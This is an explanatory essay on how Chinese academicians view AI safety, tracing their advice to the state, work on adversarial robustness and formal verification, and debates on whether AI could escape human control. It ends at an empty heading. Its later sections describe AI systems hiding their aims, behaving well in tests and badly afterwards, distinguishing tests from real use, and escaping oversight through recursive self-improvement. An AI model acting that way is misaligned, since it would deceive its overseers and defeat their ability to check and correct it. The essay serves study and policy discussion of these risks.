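# Chinese academicians on AI safety and governance

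## Who the academicians are and how their advice reaches the state

Academician (院士, *yuanshi*) is the highest title a scientist or engineer can hold in China. Members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE) hold it for life. Since 2017, when the government made artificial intelligence a national priority, some academicians have argued in public about how far people can trust AI systems, whether such systems might one day escape human control, and what the state should do about it. Several also advise ministries or brief Communist Party leaders, so their opinions matter for policy.

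CAS, founded in 1949, is mainly a research organisation, with over a hundred institutes. Its academicians belong to a separate part of it, the Academic Divisions, and many work at universities. The CAE, founded in 1994, is an honorary society that also gives advice, and it runs no laboratories. Both academies hold elections every two years. Academicians or scientific organisations nominate candidates, and existing members vote. Election brings prestige, a better chance of leading large state projects, and a place in the academies' advisory work. Much of that work consists of consulting projects, which are studies that an academy runs for the government, usually with academicians in charge.

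Professors have more say in AI policy in China than in the United States, where company executives often dominate the debate. Sheehan (2024) observed in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate. Academics also tend to fill the government's advisory bodies.

The table lists fourteen academicians who have been vocal on AI. A year in brackets shows when the person held the post. The 2018 entries come from the *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education* (China's Ministry of Education, 2018), which names the members of an expert group on AI, and from the author list of *人工智能的回顾与展望* (吴, 阳 and colleagues, 2018), a review of Chinese AI research whose co-authors include Pan, Gao, Zheng and Li Deyi.

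| Name | Academy | Main post or field | Advisory or public role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Bo (张钹) | CAS | Dean of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Tsinghua University | Led a CAS study of the AI industry (2019) |
| Andrew Yao (姚期智) | CAS | Computer scientist at Tsinghua University; Turing Award winner | Senior adviser to an international report on AI safety (2024) |
| Gao Wen (高文) | CAE | Director of Peng Cheng Laboratory; a dean at Peking University (2024) | Several state advisory bodies on science and technology |
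| Pan Yunhe (潘云鹤) | CAE | Zhejiang University; executive vice president of the CAE, 2006–2014 | Head of the national strategic advisory committee on AI (2018) |
| He Jifeng (何积丰) | CAS | Software theorist, East China Normal University | Helped direct a state research programme on trustworthy software |
| Wu Hequan (邬贺铨) | CAE | Telecommunications engineer; former vice president of the CAE | Former president of the Internet Society of China |
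| Fang Binxing (方滨兴) | CAE | Cybersecurity; former president of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | First chairman of the Cyber Security Association of China |
| Zheng Nanning (郑南宁) | CAE | Former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University | Briefed the Politburo on AI (2025) |
| Dai Qionghai (戴琼海) | CAE | Imaging and AI researcher, Tsinghua University | Succeeded Li Deyi at the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence |
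| Wu Zhaohui (吴朝晖) | CAS | AI researcher; former president of Zhejiang University | Vice minister of science and technology (2023) |
| Tan Tieniu (谭铁牛) | CAS | Computer vision, CAS Institute of Automation (2021) | Lectured to the legislature's standing committee (2018) |
| Li Deyi (李德毅) | CAE | Academy of Military Sciences (2018) | Former president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence |
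| Li Guojie (李国杰) | CAE | Computer architect, CAS Institute of Computing Technology | Former president of the China Computer Federation |
| Mei Hong (梅宏) | CAS | Software engineer, Peking University | Former president of the China Computer Federation |

### The channels

Academicians reach the leadership most directly through Politburo study sessions, where an invited expert briefs the party's top 24 or so officials on one subject. In August 2024 Sheehan described Gao Wen as the only scientist who had led such a session on AI. Zheng Nanning led another in April 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on AI safety in China. The party usually publishes the general secretary's remarks but not the lecture, so outsiders can tell who attended but can only guess what the expert said.

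The standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, has its own lecture series, to which Tan contributed a talk on AI's development and social impact (Tan 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). A few academicians hold government office. Wu Zhaohui, for example, was a vice minister when he represented China at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Being president of a professional society is a weaker way to influence the state, because it gives a scientist a platform and a membership but does not guarantee that officials will listen.

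Most advice reaches the state more slowly, through consulting projects and expert committees. Its effects are usually hard to trace, though in one case they are fairly clear.

### From "AI 2.0" to the plan of 2017

On 1 September 2016 the CAE hosted the founding meeting of an expert committee for a project called Artificial Intelligence 2.0. The Ministry of Science and Technology had commissioned the academy to draft a medium- and long-term strategy aimed at leadership in AI by 2030. The source is *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), a Fudan University news item about a professor who had joined the group. It includes the committee's working list of topics, which ranged from big data and "group intelligence" to hybrid intelligence and unmanned systems.

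Three months later Pan Yunhe, who was the academy's executive vice president until 2014, published the argument behind the project in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016). He began with three failures: the British government's disappointment with AI research in 1973, Japan's "fifth-generation" computer, which cost 850 million dollars without producing a breakthrough, and Cyc, an American attempt to type all of human common sense into a database by hand. Pan argued that in each case the technology did not fit the information environment around it. Cyc, for example, lost out to the search engine, which drew on knowledge that people were already putting online. By 2016 smartphones, sensors and big data had changed that environment. Pan concluded that AI was entering a new stage and proposed five directions of research for it.

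Ten months after the meeting, on 20 July 2017, the State Council (China's cabinet) issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its goals for 2020 include all five directions. The wording below follows DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| Pan's direction (2016) | What it means | Name in the 2017 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Big-data-based intelligence | Turning large data sets into usable knowledge | Big data intelligence |
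| Internet crowd intelligence | Many people solving problems together online | Swarm intelligence |
| Cross-media intelligence | Learning and reasoning across text, images, sound and video | Cross-medium intelligence |
| Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence | People and machines working as one system | Hybrid enhanced intelligence |
| Autonomous-intelligent systems | Unmanned vehicles, intelligent factories and similar machines | Autonomous intelligence systems |

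The shared vocabulary is weak evidence by itself, because similar ideas were already circulating. The ministry's commission and later events make the case much stronger. The State Council's plan provided for a strategic advisory committee on AI, and Pan was its chief by July 2018. In his editorial *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2018) set out the plan's research goals and then cited his own papers for what the next generation of AI would be like. The science ministry's call for research proposals, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南* (科技部, 2020), used the same five directions to frame a programme that offered about 560 million yuan that year for 22 research tasks.

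The State Council added much that Pan had left out, including brain-inspired computing, the transfer of AI between civilian and military research, and nearly everything on safety and ethics. Pan had mentioned the warnings of "several famous scientists" that AI might end the human race, but only as a sign of public excitement, and he thought it unlikely that machines would surpass human general intelligence in the next 60 years. His remark that deep-learning models, the many-layered neural networks behind most modern AI, are hard to explain and generalise came closest to the later debates.

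The plan is far more worried. Near the start the State Council listed the troubles that AI might bring, among them lost jobs, violations of privacy and damage to international norms, and undertook to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". It then set dates:

- by 2020, initial ethical norms and regulations in some areas;
- by 2025, a first set of AI laws, together with the capacity to assess and control AI's security risks;
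- by 2030, a more comprehensive system of law and ethics.

In the plan's fifth part, the State Council called for research on who bears civil and criminal responsibility when AI is involved, a system for tracing decisions back to those accountable, a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and solutions for emergencies. It planned two tiers of supervision, one to hold designers accountable and the other to oversee how people apply the technology, supported by test methods and an early-warning mechanism. It also proposed studying "robot alienation" with other countries, but did not explain the term. For the near term, though, it emphasized employment.

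These passages cannot have come from Pan's article. They may have come from other parts of the CAE's work, or from officials and lawyers elsewhere. The case shows only that the CAE largely set the state's research agenda for AI in 2016 and 2017, when its leading voice on the subject said almost nothing about safety.

### The academies turn to safety

That changed within two years. In March 2019 the CAE launched a major consulting project on the "secure and independently controlled" development of new-generation AI (新一代人工智能安全与自主可控发展战略研究), and its results appeared as a set of papers in the academy's journal in June 2021. In *我国人工智能核心软硬件发展战略研究*, 高, 符 and colleagues (2021) asked the state to put chips and basic software into its top-level innovation plans and to spend more on research. (The first author is Gao Lei, not Gao Wen.) In *多无人系统协同中的人工智能安全探索*, 施, 王 and colleagues (2021) looked at groups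 of unmanned vehicles and aircraft, a technology they considered transformative for national defence. They judged research on its AI safety to be in its infancy and proposed a national platform for verifying such systems. Other papers covered the policing of online content and, with Gao Wen as a co-author, the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do.

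Gao Wen also contributed to the project's study of ethics. 刘, 杨 and 高 (2021), in *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究*, recommended widening the scope of supervision in stages as the technology advances, combining ethics, law and policy in one framework, and setting up ethics oversight bodies at several levels. They also asked for "relatively sufficient" room for public discussion so that everyone with a stake could take part in debates on AI safety, an unusual request in a paper written for the Chinese government.

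CAS took a similar approach on a smaller scale. Zhang Bo headed a task force of its Academic Divisions that studied AI as both a discipline and an industry, and the academy published the results as *Recommendations for the Development of the AI Industry in China* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2019). As the title suggests, the main concern was growth. The Academic Divisions separately funded the work behind *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策* (张, 张 and 谭, 2021), whose third author is Tan Tieniu. The paper surveys the ethical risks of AI and the principles on which experts already agreed, and proposes a governance system that combines education reform, ethical norms, technical tools, legal regulation and international cooperation. Few people would object to these proposals, but they are so general that they leave the ministries to decide what to do.

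### What *anquan* means

The CAE project's title is hard to translate into English because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm). Context usually makes clear which is meant, but not always. DigiChina's translators, for instance, rendered *anquan* as "safe" in a passage of the 2017 plan about development and as "security" in another about assessment.

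"Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) is just as ambiguous. In the title of the CAE project it is part of the phrase *zizhu kekong*, "independently controlled", which refers to whether China can build its AI without foreign suppliers. That is why a paper on chips appears alongside one on AGI. In discussions of AI risk, the same word can mean that people are able to predict, correct and stop a machine. For years party leaders promised AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan thought the context suggested they meant national security and sovereign control rather than the technical safety of the systems.

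The leaders now use the words in both ways. In June 2026 the party's main newspaper, 人民日报, treated AI *anquan* as a matter of national security, whose boundaries AI was redrawing, in *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026). A month later President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control and that measures against loss of control must keep pace, according to *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* by 魏, 周 and colleagues (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. So when an academician calls for more attention to *anquan*, readers have to tell from his examples whether he fears losing control of AI, foreign hackers or an American export ban. Some speakers are more exact. Zhang Bo, for example, separates *lanyong* (滥用), the deliberate abuse of AI, from *wuyong* (误用), its accidental misuse.

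### How far to believe a public statement

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on three AI researchers, argues that Chinese scientists speak within political limits. In its account, prudent scientists do not contradict the party's guidelines, and prominent figures occasionally deliver messages on instruction, whether or not they agree with them. But experts have considerable room to say what they think on questions the leadership has not decided. Comparing the date of a statement with the date of the official line is therefore a rough test of how freely a scientist spoke.

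In September 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry wrote the demand that AI stay under human control into a set of ethical norms, and Xi adopted it in October 2023. An academician who repeats it in 2026 therefore reveals very little about his own views. Gao Wen was already worrying about control in 2021, so he had picked the subject before Xi adopted the demand. Repeating the party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security also reveals very little about the speaker. The saying was already old in 2024, and 财新网's *对话龚克* (2026), an interview with the scientist and educator Gong Ke, still used it as a headline.

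The academicians' public disagreements are evidence that they are not all repeating an agreed position. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Gao Wen called AGI a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety.

Academicians may also have private motives for warning about AI. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems, so he has some reason to stress their flaws. Others may enjoy associating with famous foreign scientists who warn about AI. Logogram considers this most likely among people whose interest in the subject is recent and slight.

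The warnings are probably not a show for foreigners. Most of the speeches and articles that Logogram collected are in Chinese and appeared on Chinese platforms, and many speakers were addressing entirely Chinese audiences, with no promotion abroad. This is weaker evidence that the speakers are sincere, since a domestic audience includes the officials who hand out research money.

As far as Concordia AI could tell, Zheng Nanning first spoke publicly about advanced AI slipping out of control in July 2025, three months after his session with the Politburo. He may have given the leadership the same warning in April, or he may equally have learned at the session that the subject was now safe to raise.

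## Trustworthy and controllable AI as an engineering problem

Several academicians trace the dangers of AI mainly to how engineers build it. They see a system that makes wild mistakes or ignores its instructions as a badly made product that needs better engineering, but they disagree about what that engineering involves. Zhang Bo wants to rebuild AI on a new theory, Fang Binxing wants to fit it with a restraint, and Zheng Nanning wants to combine it with human judgement.

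### Zhang Bo's three generations

Zhang, who helped set up Tsinghua University's AI research group in 1978, divides the history of AI into generations. He explained the scheme most fully in a review with two younger Tsinghua colleagues, *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of AI"; Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2020).

First-generation AI ran on knowledge that people had written down as symbols and rules. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, used rules drawn from 700,000 games between masters. People can follow such a program's reasoning because every symbol has a meaning. But the method works only where the rules are clear and nothing is hidden, as in chess. Somebody also has to enter the knowledge by hand, and Zhang and his colleagues compared building a usable store of common sense to the Manhattan Project.

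Second-generation AI, which is mostly deep learning, finds patterns in data instead. On ImageNet, a standard collection of 14 million pictures, the error rate fell from 50% in 2011 to 3.57% in 2015, below the human rate of about 5.1%. In theory, a deep network will converge on the right answer if its training examples are extremely numerous, complete and free of noise. Real data never meet those conditions, and the review uses a photograph of the Alps to show what can go wrong.

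The Inception v3 network labelled the photograph correctly, with 94.39% confidence. The researchers then calculated which small changes to the pixels would push the network towards a mistake, made those changes, and repeated the process ten times. The picture looked unchanged to a person, but the network now labelled it "dog", with 99.99% confidence.

Another of the team's experiments suggests why. A different network had learned to recognize a fragment that usually appears with birds, without learning what a bird is. One of its artificial neurons responded most strongly to a small patch of a bird's head. Altered pictures of people, beer bottles and horses that contained a similar patch activated the same neuron, and the network classified them as birds.

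Third-generation AI would combine the knowledge of the first generation with the data of the second. Zhang and his colleagues described two ways to build it. One imitates the brain. Part of the system processes sights and sounds as numbers, another part reasons with symbols, and knowledge guides the learning between them. The system would learn meaningful parts, such as a dog's legs, head and tail, and combine them into the idea of a dog. It could then explain its answer by pointing to the parts, and a little noise should be less likely to cause a mistake.

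The other way keeps everything in numerical form and repairs deep learning from within. For example, engineers can use Bayesian methods, which weigh many possible explanations of the data instead of trusting one. If d is the data, hᵢ is one possible explanation and X is the thing to predict, then

p(X | d) = Σᵢ p(X | hᵢ) p(hᵢ | d)

Each explanation yields its own prediction, and more probable explanations get more weight. When the predictions disagree, the system can treat its answer as uncertain, which Inception v3 could not do when it classified the image of the dog.

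The team also built defences against doctored pictures. One, a filter that removes the harmful noise, won an international competition in 2017. But the researchers admitted that most defences rest on trial and error, and that attackers soon break many of them. They also acknowledged that scientists know little about how the brain works and that nobody could tell how far better algorithms would fix deep learning's flaws, so they recommended trying both approaches at once. The English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2023), still called for "a new explainable and robust AI theory".

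Zhang had good evidence that the problem existed but much less that the proposed solution would work. His position at RealAI matters little here, because anyone with a copy of the network can repeat the experiment.

### Losing control of simple machines

The review is about robustness and explanation and has very little on control. Zhang turned to control in November 2022, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, about three weeks before the release of ChatGPT. He said people had expected to lose control of machines only when machine intelligence came close to ours, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary" (Logogram's translation). *Experts* (Cui 2022), a report for China Daily, has the milder wording that people have "started to lose control sooner than expected".

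Either version sounds more alarming than the examples Zhang gave. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, distinguishes two senses of "loss of control". A system may stop following its rules or people's wishes, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it. Zhang was talking about programs that produce biased or false text and algorithms that misbehave under attack. These fit the first, milder sense, because their owners could still switch them off. But in the same speech he called for precautions against losing control of robots that might become sentient.

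Zhang recommended legal constraints and public scrutiny to deal with deliberate misuse. For accidents, he wanted rigorous evaluation, supervision throughout research, development and use, and remedial measures prepared in advance. He took fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) seriously, but at the time he dismissed the danger that people would use AI to create weapons. The doctored photograph involves both misuse and accident, since the attacker means harm but succeeds only because of an unintended flaw, which a law against such attacks would not fix.

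Zhang has also argued that machines cannot become intelligent if they obey people completely, and that they need "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". This is true of a machine's methods but much less obviously true of its goals. A delivery robot must be free to find its way round a blocked street, but it does not need the freedom to decide what to deliver.

Zhang expects people to lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than they are, and wants it restricted and regulated. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness" (主观意识). Logogram thinks he probably means long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan, rather than feelings. Discussing language models, Zhang has speculated that only a self-aware system could fully share human values, but he sees no need for that, because machine intelligence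 does not have to resemble ours.

Third-generation AI would not prevent the loss of control that Zhang predicts. A machine could resist every image altered to fool it, explain each of its decisions and still escape its owners' control. Zhang relies on regulation to address that danger instead.

### What a proof can guarantee

If attackers keep breaking defences that engineers find by trial and error, one answer is to demand a proof. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. It is He Jifeng's home ground: with the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, he developed a unified mathematical theory of programming. For a classifier f and an input x, a typical requirement is

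for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

Here x′ is an altered version of the input x, and ‖x′ − x‖ is its distance from the original, measured for instance by the largest change to any one pixel. The formula means that no input within distance ε of x changes the classifier's answer. If x is the photograph of the Alps and ε is at least as large as the added noise, the doctored picture is a counterexample. A proof rules out all counterexamples, including those no attacker has thought of yet, whereas testers can find them one at a time.

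For a simple classifier, the proof that small changes cannot flip the answer takes one line. Suppose the classifier answers "dog" whenever the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b is positive. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the sum cannot change by more than ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so the answer stays the same whenever the sum is further from zero than that. A picture may contain hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so tiny changes can add up to a large one, which helps explain why invisible noise can change the answer. Deep networks stack many layers of such sums with nonlinear steps in between. Exact proofs soon take too long, and faster methods are often inconclusive, so the approach scales badly to networks as large as today's language models.

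A proof of robustness also guarantees less than people may assume. A classifier that answers "dog" to every picture meets the requirement perfectly.

It is harder still to state a requirement such as "do not deceive". One attempt might run: in every conversation, the model never asserts something it represents as false in order to make the user believe it. Nobody knows how to turn this into mathematics:

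- Distance is little help with language. A change of a few pixels should not alter the right answer, but the single word "not" can reverse it.
- To check what a model "represents as false", engineers would need a dependable way to read beliefs from billions of numerical weights.
- "In order to" refers to intent, which has no agreed definition for a neural network.
- The rule is too narrow, since a model can deceive with true statements by leaving out the fact that matters. A cruder ban on all false statements would stop it from helping a novelist write a liar's dialogue.

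Engineers can still prove narrower claims, such as that a program never sends a certain file outside a company's network. These proofs are useful, but they cover the program's actions, not its honesty. Andrew Yao, too, worries that AI lacks theoretical guarantees.

### Wu Jiangxing's built-in defects

Wu Jiangxing, a CAE academician who specialises in network security, doubts that ordinary improvements will ever make generative AI's behaviour certain. He presented this argument at a cybersecurity conference in Chengdu in January 2026. In *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*, a report for the newspaper Global Times, Ma (2026) writes that Wu first argued that the basic design of the computers that run AI makes it impossible to exclude every flaw, so nobody can say exactly where safe operation ends. Wu then cited research by OpenAI as mathematical proof that language models must sometimes "hallucinate", or make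 things up, because of the statistical nature of their training data.

Wu concluded that better data, training methods and model designs cannot remove the uncertainty. He was equally doubtful about red-teaming, in which one group attacks a system while another defends it. He argued that in most AI failures, the model goes wrong without being attacked.

This last point is a useful correction to Zhang's emphasis on attacks. The rest of the argument is weaker than it seems. Banks and airlines also run on computers with undiscovered flaws, and people rely on them because failures are rare and somebody is responsible when they happen. A model that lacks an answer can also decline to reply instead of inventing one, though this makes it less useful.

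Wu proposes what he calls endogenous safety (内生安全), in which a system's structure keeps it safe without endless patching. In his earlier work on networks, this meant running several differently built components side by side and comparing their outputs, so that a flaw in one would show up as a disagreement. Zhang's team had tried something similar with images, training a group of models to agree on the right answer but differ on the wrong ones. The approach is harder to apply to language models because many of them learn from much the same text and may make the same mistake.

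He also asked for trusted safety standards like those of the car industry, so that users, and industries such as power and finance, would dare to use AI and regulators would know what to measure. This is the more practical half of his proposal. Car makers measure how a car fails and keep the risk within limits, rather than proving that it can never crash. But measurement is difficult too. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026) described defences for AI as still exploratory, and found that testing was becoming harder and that older management methods fitted AI poorly.

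### A restraint from outside

Fang Binxing divides the subject into three parts, which also separate the two meanings of *anquan*. His book *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety* (Fang, 2025) covers:

- **AI for security:** the use of AI to protect computer networks and other systems.
- **AI security:** weaknesses inside AI itself. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security*, a chapter that Fang co-wrote, look for them in a system's data, software framework, algorithms, model and operation.
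- **AI safety:** the harm that AI may do to people and things around it.

The Alps photograph is a problem of AI security, while a robot that knocks someone over is a problem of AI safety. The two categories overlap when an attacker fools a self-driving car's camera, because a weakness inside the system then leads to injuries outside it. The distinction is still useful because a system can be secure against hackers and yet endanger people.

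Fang proposes a "safety hoop", an external restraint on machines that act on their own, which he calls "AI actants". The name recalls the golden band in the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, which tightens around the Monkey King's head when his master recites a spell. The advantage of an external restraint is that engineers can add it without first understanding or redesigning the machine's neural network. They can already fit an emergency stop to a factory robot, for example, whereas Zhang's new theory may take decades.

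Any such restraint must recognise danger in time, be able to intervene, and be protected from tampering by the machine. Stopping must also be safe, which it is not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. All of this is harder with AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. An agent has no body to restrain and may run as many copies at once, so the nearest equivalent to a physical restraint is a limit on the files, accounts and tools it can reach. Peng and Liu (2026) found that agents built on language models have critical weaknesses that existing security frameworks do not address.

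### Zheng Nanning's human partner

Zheng preferred to include people in AI systems. Zheng, Liu and Ren (2017) argued in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence* that machines, however intelligent, will never completely replace people, because human life is uncertain and people's problems are open-ended. The article came out a few months before the State Council made "hybrid enhanced intelligence" one of its research priorities.

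Zheng and his co-authors described two forms. In the human-in-the-loop form, people and machines work on a task together, as when a program marks suspicious areas on a scan and a doctor makes the diagnosis. In the other form, engineers build a learning system that models human thinking, including intuition, memory and a grasp of cause and effect. A self-driving car of this kind might slow down when a ball rolls into the road, because it has learned that a child may follow. This form resembles Zhang's brain-like design and may make a machine more sensible, but only the human-in-the-loop form gives a person the chance to overrule the machine.

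Even there, the article presents people mainly as a source of abilities that machines lack. It gives weaker support for using people as guards, a role that matters more for preventing the loss of control Zheng warned about in 2025. People in that role face at least three difficulties.

The most obvious objection to human review is the volume of decisions. If a system makes a serious mistake once in every 10,000 decisions, a reviewer who checks one decision a minute for eight hours has about a 5% chance of seeing a mistake that day. Wu Jiangxing made the same objection in Chengdu, saying that people cannot keep up with so much AI activity. He thought that conventional automated monitoring could not either.

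A common solution is for the machine to refer a case to a person when its confidence is low. This saves a great deal of work, but it fails when the machine is confident and wrong. In the dog example, Inception v3 gave its wrong answer with 99.99% confidence, so it would not have referred the case.

Human review is hardest when the machine is more capable than the reviewer, and whether it still works then depends on the task. Someone can easily check a route through a maze that they could never have found, and software can check a long mathematical proof line by line. A business strategy or a new drug is harder to check because it may take years to show that it works. Review can still work where answers are easy to check and people have time to stop the action, but elsewhere the reviewer may be approving things on trust.

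### What language models have changed

Large language models have overtaken part of Zhang's programme. In 2020 he and his colleagues reported that AI systems did only slightly better than chance on multiple-choice questions about textbook diagrams. Models that accept both text and images now handle such questions well, mostly because of more data and computing power, and without a separate symbolic system modelled on the brain. Language models do now use symbolic tools in another form, by searching databases, writing programs and running proof-checking software.

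The flaws he described have proved more lasting. Attackers once altered pixels, and they now also word prompts to make a model ignore its rules, a technique known as jailbreaking. Slides by Concordia AI on Chinese safety research describe work on robustness as strong, but research on interpreting the most advanced models as more limited. Chinese scientists have therefore made less progress on explanation, the half of Zhang's agenda that might reveal why a model misbehaves.

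Some academicians still describe large models much as Zhang described deep learning in 2020. In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), an interview about the risks of agents, Wu Hequan said that large models have strong abilities but rely mainly on statistics and lack genuine perception. That may be right, but it is a poor guide to what they can do, and an agent without genuine perception can still delete the wrong files.

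Safety by construction is a popular slogan but hard to practise. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants developers to move from making AI safe to making safe AI, with safety built in from the start, and points to his laboratory's SafeWork research. The laboratory trained the main SafeWork model, SafeWork-R1, first on examples of step-by-step reasoning and then with rewards for answers that a computer can verify. Logogram saw no fundamental difference between this method and how other leading developers train their models. If so, the method does not offer the kind of structural guarantee that Wu Jiangxing has in mind.

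Language models can aid formal verification by helping to write both a program and the proof that it works. A separate checker rejects the proof if it contains an error, so nobody has to trust the model. Other SafeWork projects include verifying AI-written code. The guarantee covers only the program, so the model that wrote it may still mislead users in other conversations.

Language models could also help Zheng's human reviewer by reading another system's work and marking the doubtful parts. Researchers call the broader aim scalable oversight, meaning supervision that keeps up as AI grows more capable. Logogram regards it as more a research goal than a mature technique, and the reviewer would still have to decide whether to believe the model doing the checking.

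## Whether AI could escape human control

In 2021 Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and five co-authors published a paper on the security risks of AGI and possible technical countermeasures, as part of the CAE's project on secure AI. Huang is a Peking University professor who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research organisation. Logogram considers the paper one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of AGI. Gao, Huang and their colleagues worried that machines might become too capable to control, as well as about the foolish mistakes discussed in Zhang Bo's 2020 review.

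### The argument of 2021

The paper traces the risks of AGI to three sources: models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that people cannot control. To illustrate unreliability, the researchers recalled a European rocket that failed because its hardware could not store a number with so many digits. That was an ordinary engineering failure, and it has little to do with machines that disobey. Their argument about disobedience is spread over several sections, but it runs roughly like this:

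1. People can control the first version of an AGI well. It may then redesign itself more efficiently than people could, and each improvement speeds up the next, until it is far beyond human understanding. This is recursive self-improvement.
2. Nobody can see how the system reaches its decisions, so nobody can confirm what it is aiming at.
3. Watching its behaviour does not solve the problem, because good behaviour in early tests does not predict good behaviour later.
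4. People must therefore settle its motives before it becomes powerful.

The argument that AI could escape human control depends mostly on the difficulty of testing it. Gao, Huang and their colleagues compared this difficulty to the "principal-agent" problem in economics, in which an employer cannot watch everything an employee does. An AGI could analyse each situation and choose a different strategy for it. People can control the AGI and have little to fear while it is weak, but it may stop obeying once it surpasses them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this reversal the "treacherous turn".

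The researchers proposed to assess an AGI's capability, motivation and behaviour. By their own reasoning, the assessments of motivation and behaviour may fail when they matter most, because motives become hard to judge when a system is more intelligent than its judges, and behaviour may mislead. The remaining assessment is of capability, where the threshold they cared about was the point at which a computer can design intelligence without human help.

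They borrowed Bostrom's four ways of choosing a machine's motives. Developers could write down rules or goals, but rules cannot cover every situation, and a machine told to make people smile might do so by stimulating their facial muscles. Developers could also limit the machine's ambitions. They could start with a well-motivated system and make it more intelligent, though its motives might change in the process. Or they could give it a procedure for working out the right standard, rather than the standard itself.

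The paper's more practical advice was to restrict what the system may do, monitor its actions continuously and interrupt it from outside when it misbehaves. The researchers also admitted that China lagged behind other countries on the subject, because its universities and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to the security of AGI.

They wrote that if AI set off an "intelligence explosion", the default result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Their argument supports only the much weaker conclusion that a system might improve itself, might hide its aims and might have harmful ones.

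### The trouble with "consciousness"

Logogram finds the paper meandering and confused, above all about consciousness. The researchers hoped in one passage that AGI would develop a human-like consciousness as it learns how to learn, but elsewhere said that consciousness allows a machine to evade control. The remedies are muddled too. The researchers called evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidates and keep the best, a feasible way to give AGI human values, but a paragraph later decided that reproducing human values would require simulating the whole brain. They also recommended building AGI to acquire new knowledge automatically, then concluded that it should serve people passively "rather than learning on its own initiative".

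The criticism is fair, but the argument does not depend on AI being conscious. A system could behave well in tests and badly afterwards if it had a goal that conflicted with its instructions, could tell when people were testing it, and had the means to act. There is now evidence for the second condition. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific review, reports that some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This undermines safety tests whatever its cause, but it does not prove that the models have hidden goals, since training may have rewarded caution in situations that look like tests.

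Gao has since sounded less worried, at least about timing. In July 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility. Huang has repeatedly predicted that it will arrive around 2045. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models, but he later said it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear.

### Zheng Nanning on self-improvement

Zheng discussed recursive self-improvement in a keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. His main subject was a shift towards "intent-driven" AI, which understands goals, makes plans and works with other AI systems. According to Concordia AI, he argued that AI was already showing some capacity to improve itself, and that once it directed its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that companies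 or countries that rushed to deploy AI might gain a temporary advantage but would probably weaken explainability and human oversight.

Concordia AI thought the speech notable because Zheng had recently briefed the Politburo. The speech also came a year before Xi Jinping publicly asked for measures against loss of control. But the warning was a small part of it, since only one of Zheng's slides dealt with safety and governance.

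Whether self-improvement would run away depends on two opposing effects. Better AI speeds up research, while the problems that remain get harder. Suppose the first generation of a system takes T months to build, and each later generation takes r times as long as the one before. Ten generations then take

T(1 − r¹⁰) / (1 − r) months

If T is 12 and r is 0.8, ten generations take about four and a half years, and all later generations would fit into the next six months. If r is 1.1, ten generations take about 16 years and progress keeps slowing down. The model is crude, because r would not stay constant and data centres take time to build. But it explains how two well-informed people can disagree so widely when one thinks r is a little below 1 and the other thinks it is a little above.

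The evidence does not yet settle whether AI could escape human control. *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (Hu Dingkun, 2026), an article in Science and Technology Daily, reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI laboratories had signed an open letter in July 2026 warning about the automation of AI research. A month later the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, concluded that nobody yet knew how much automated research would add to AI's capabilities or its risks. Even if r is above 1, AI still becomes very capable in the end, and people have longer to prepare.

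### Andrew Yao

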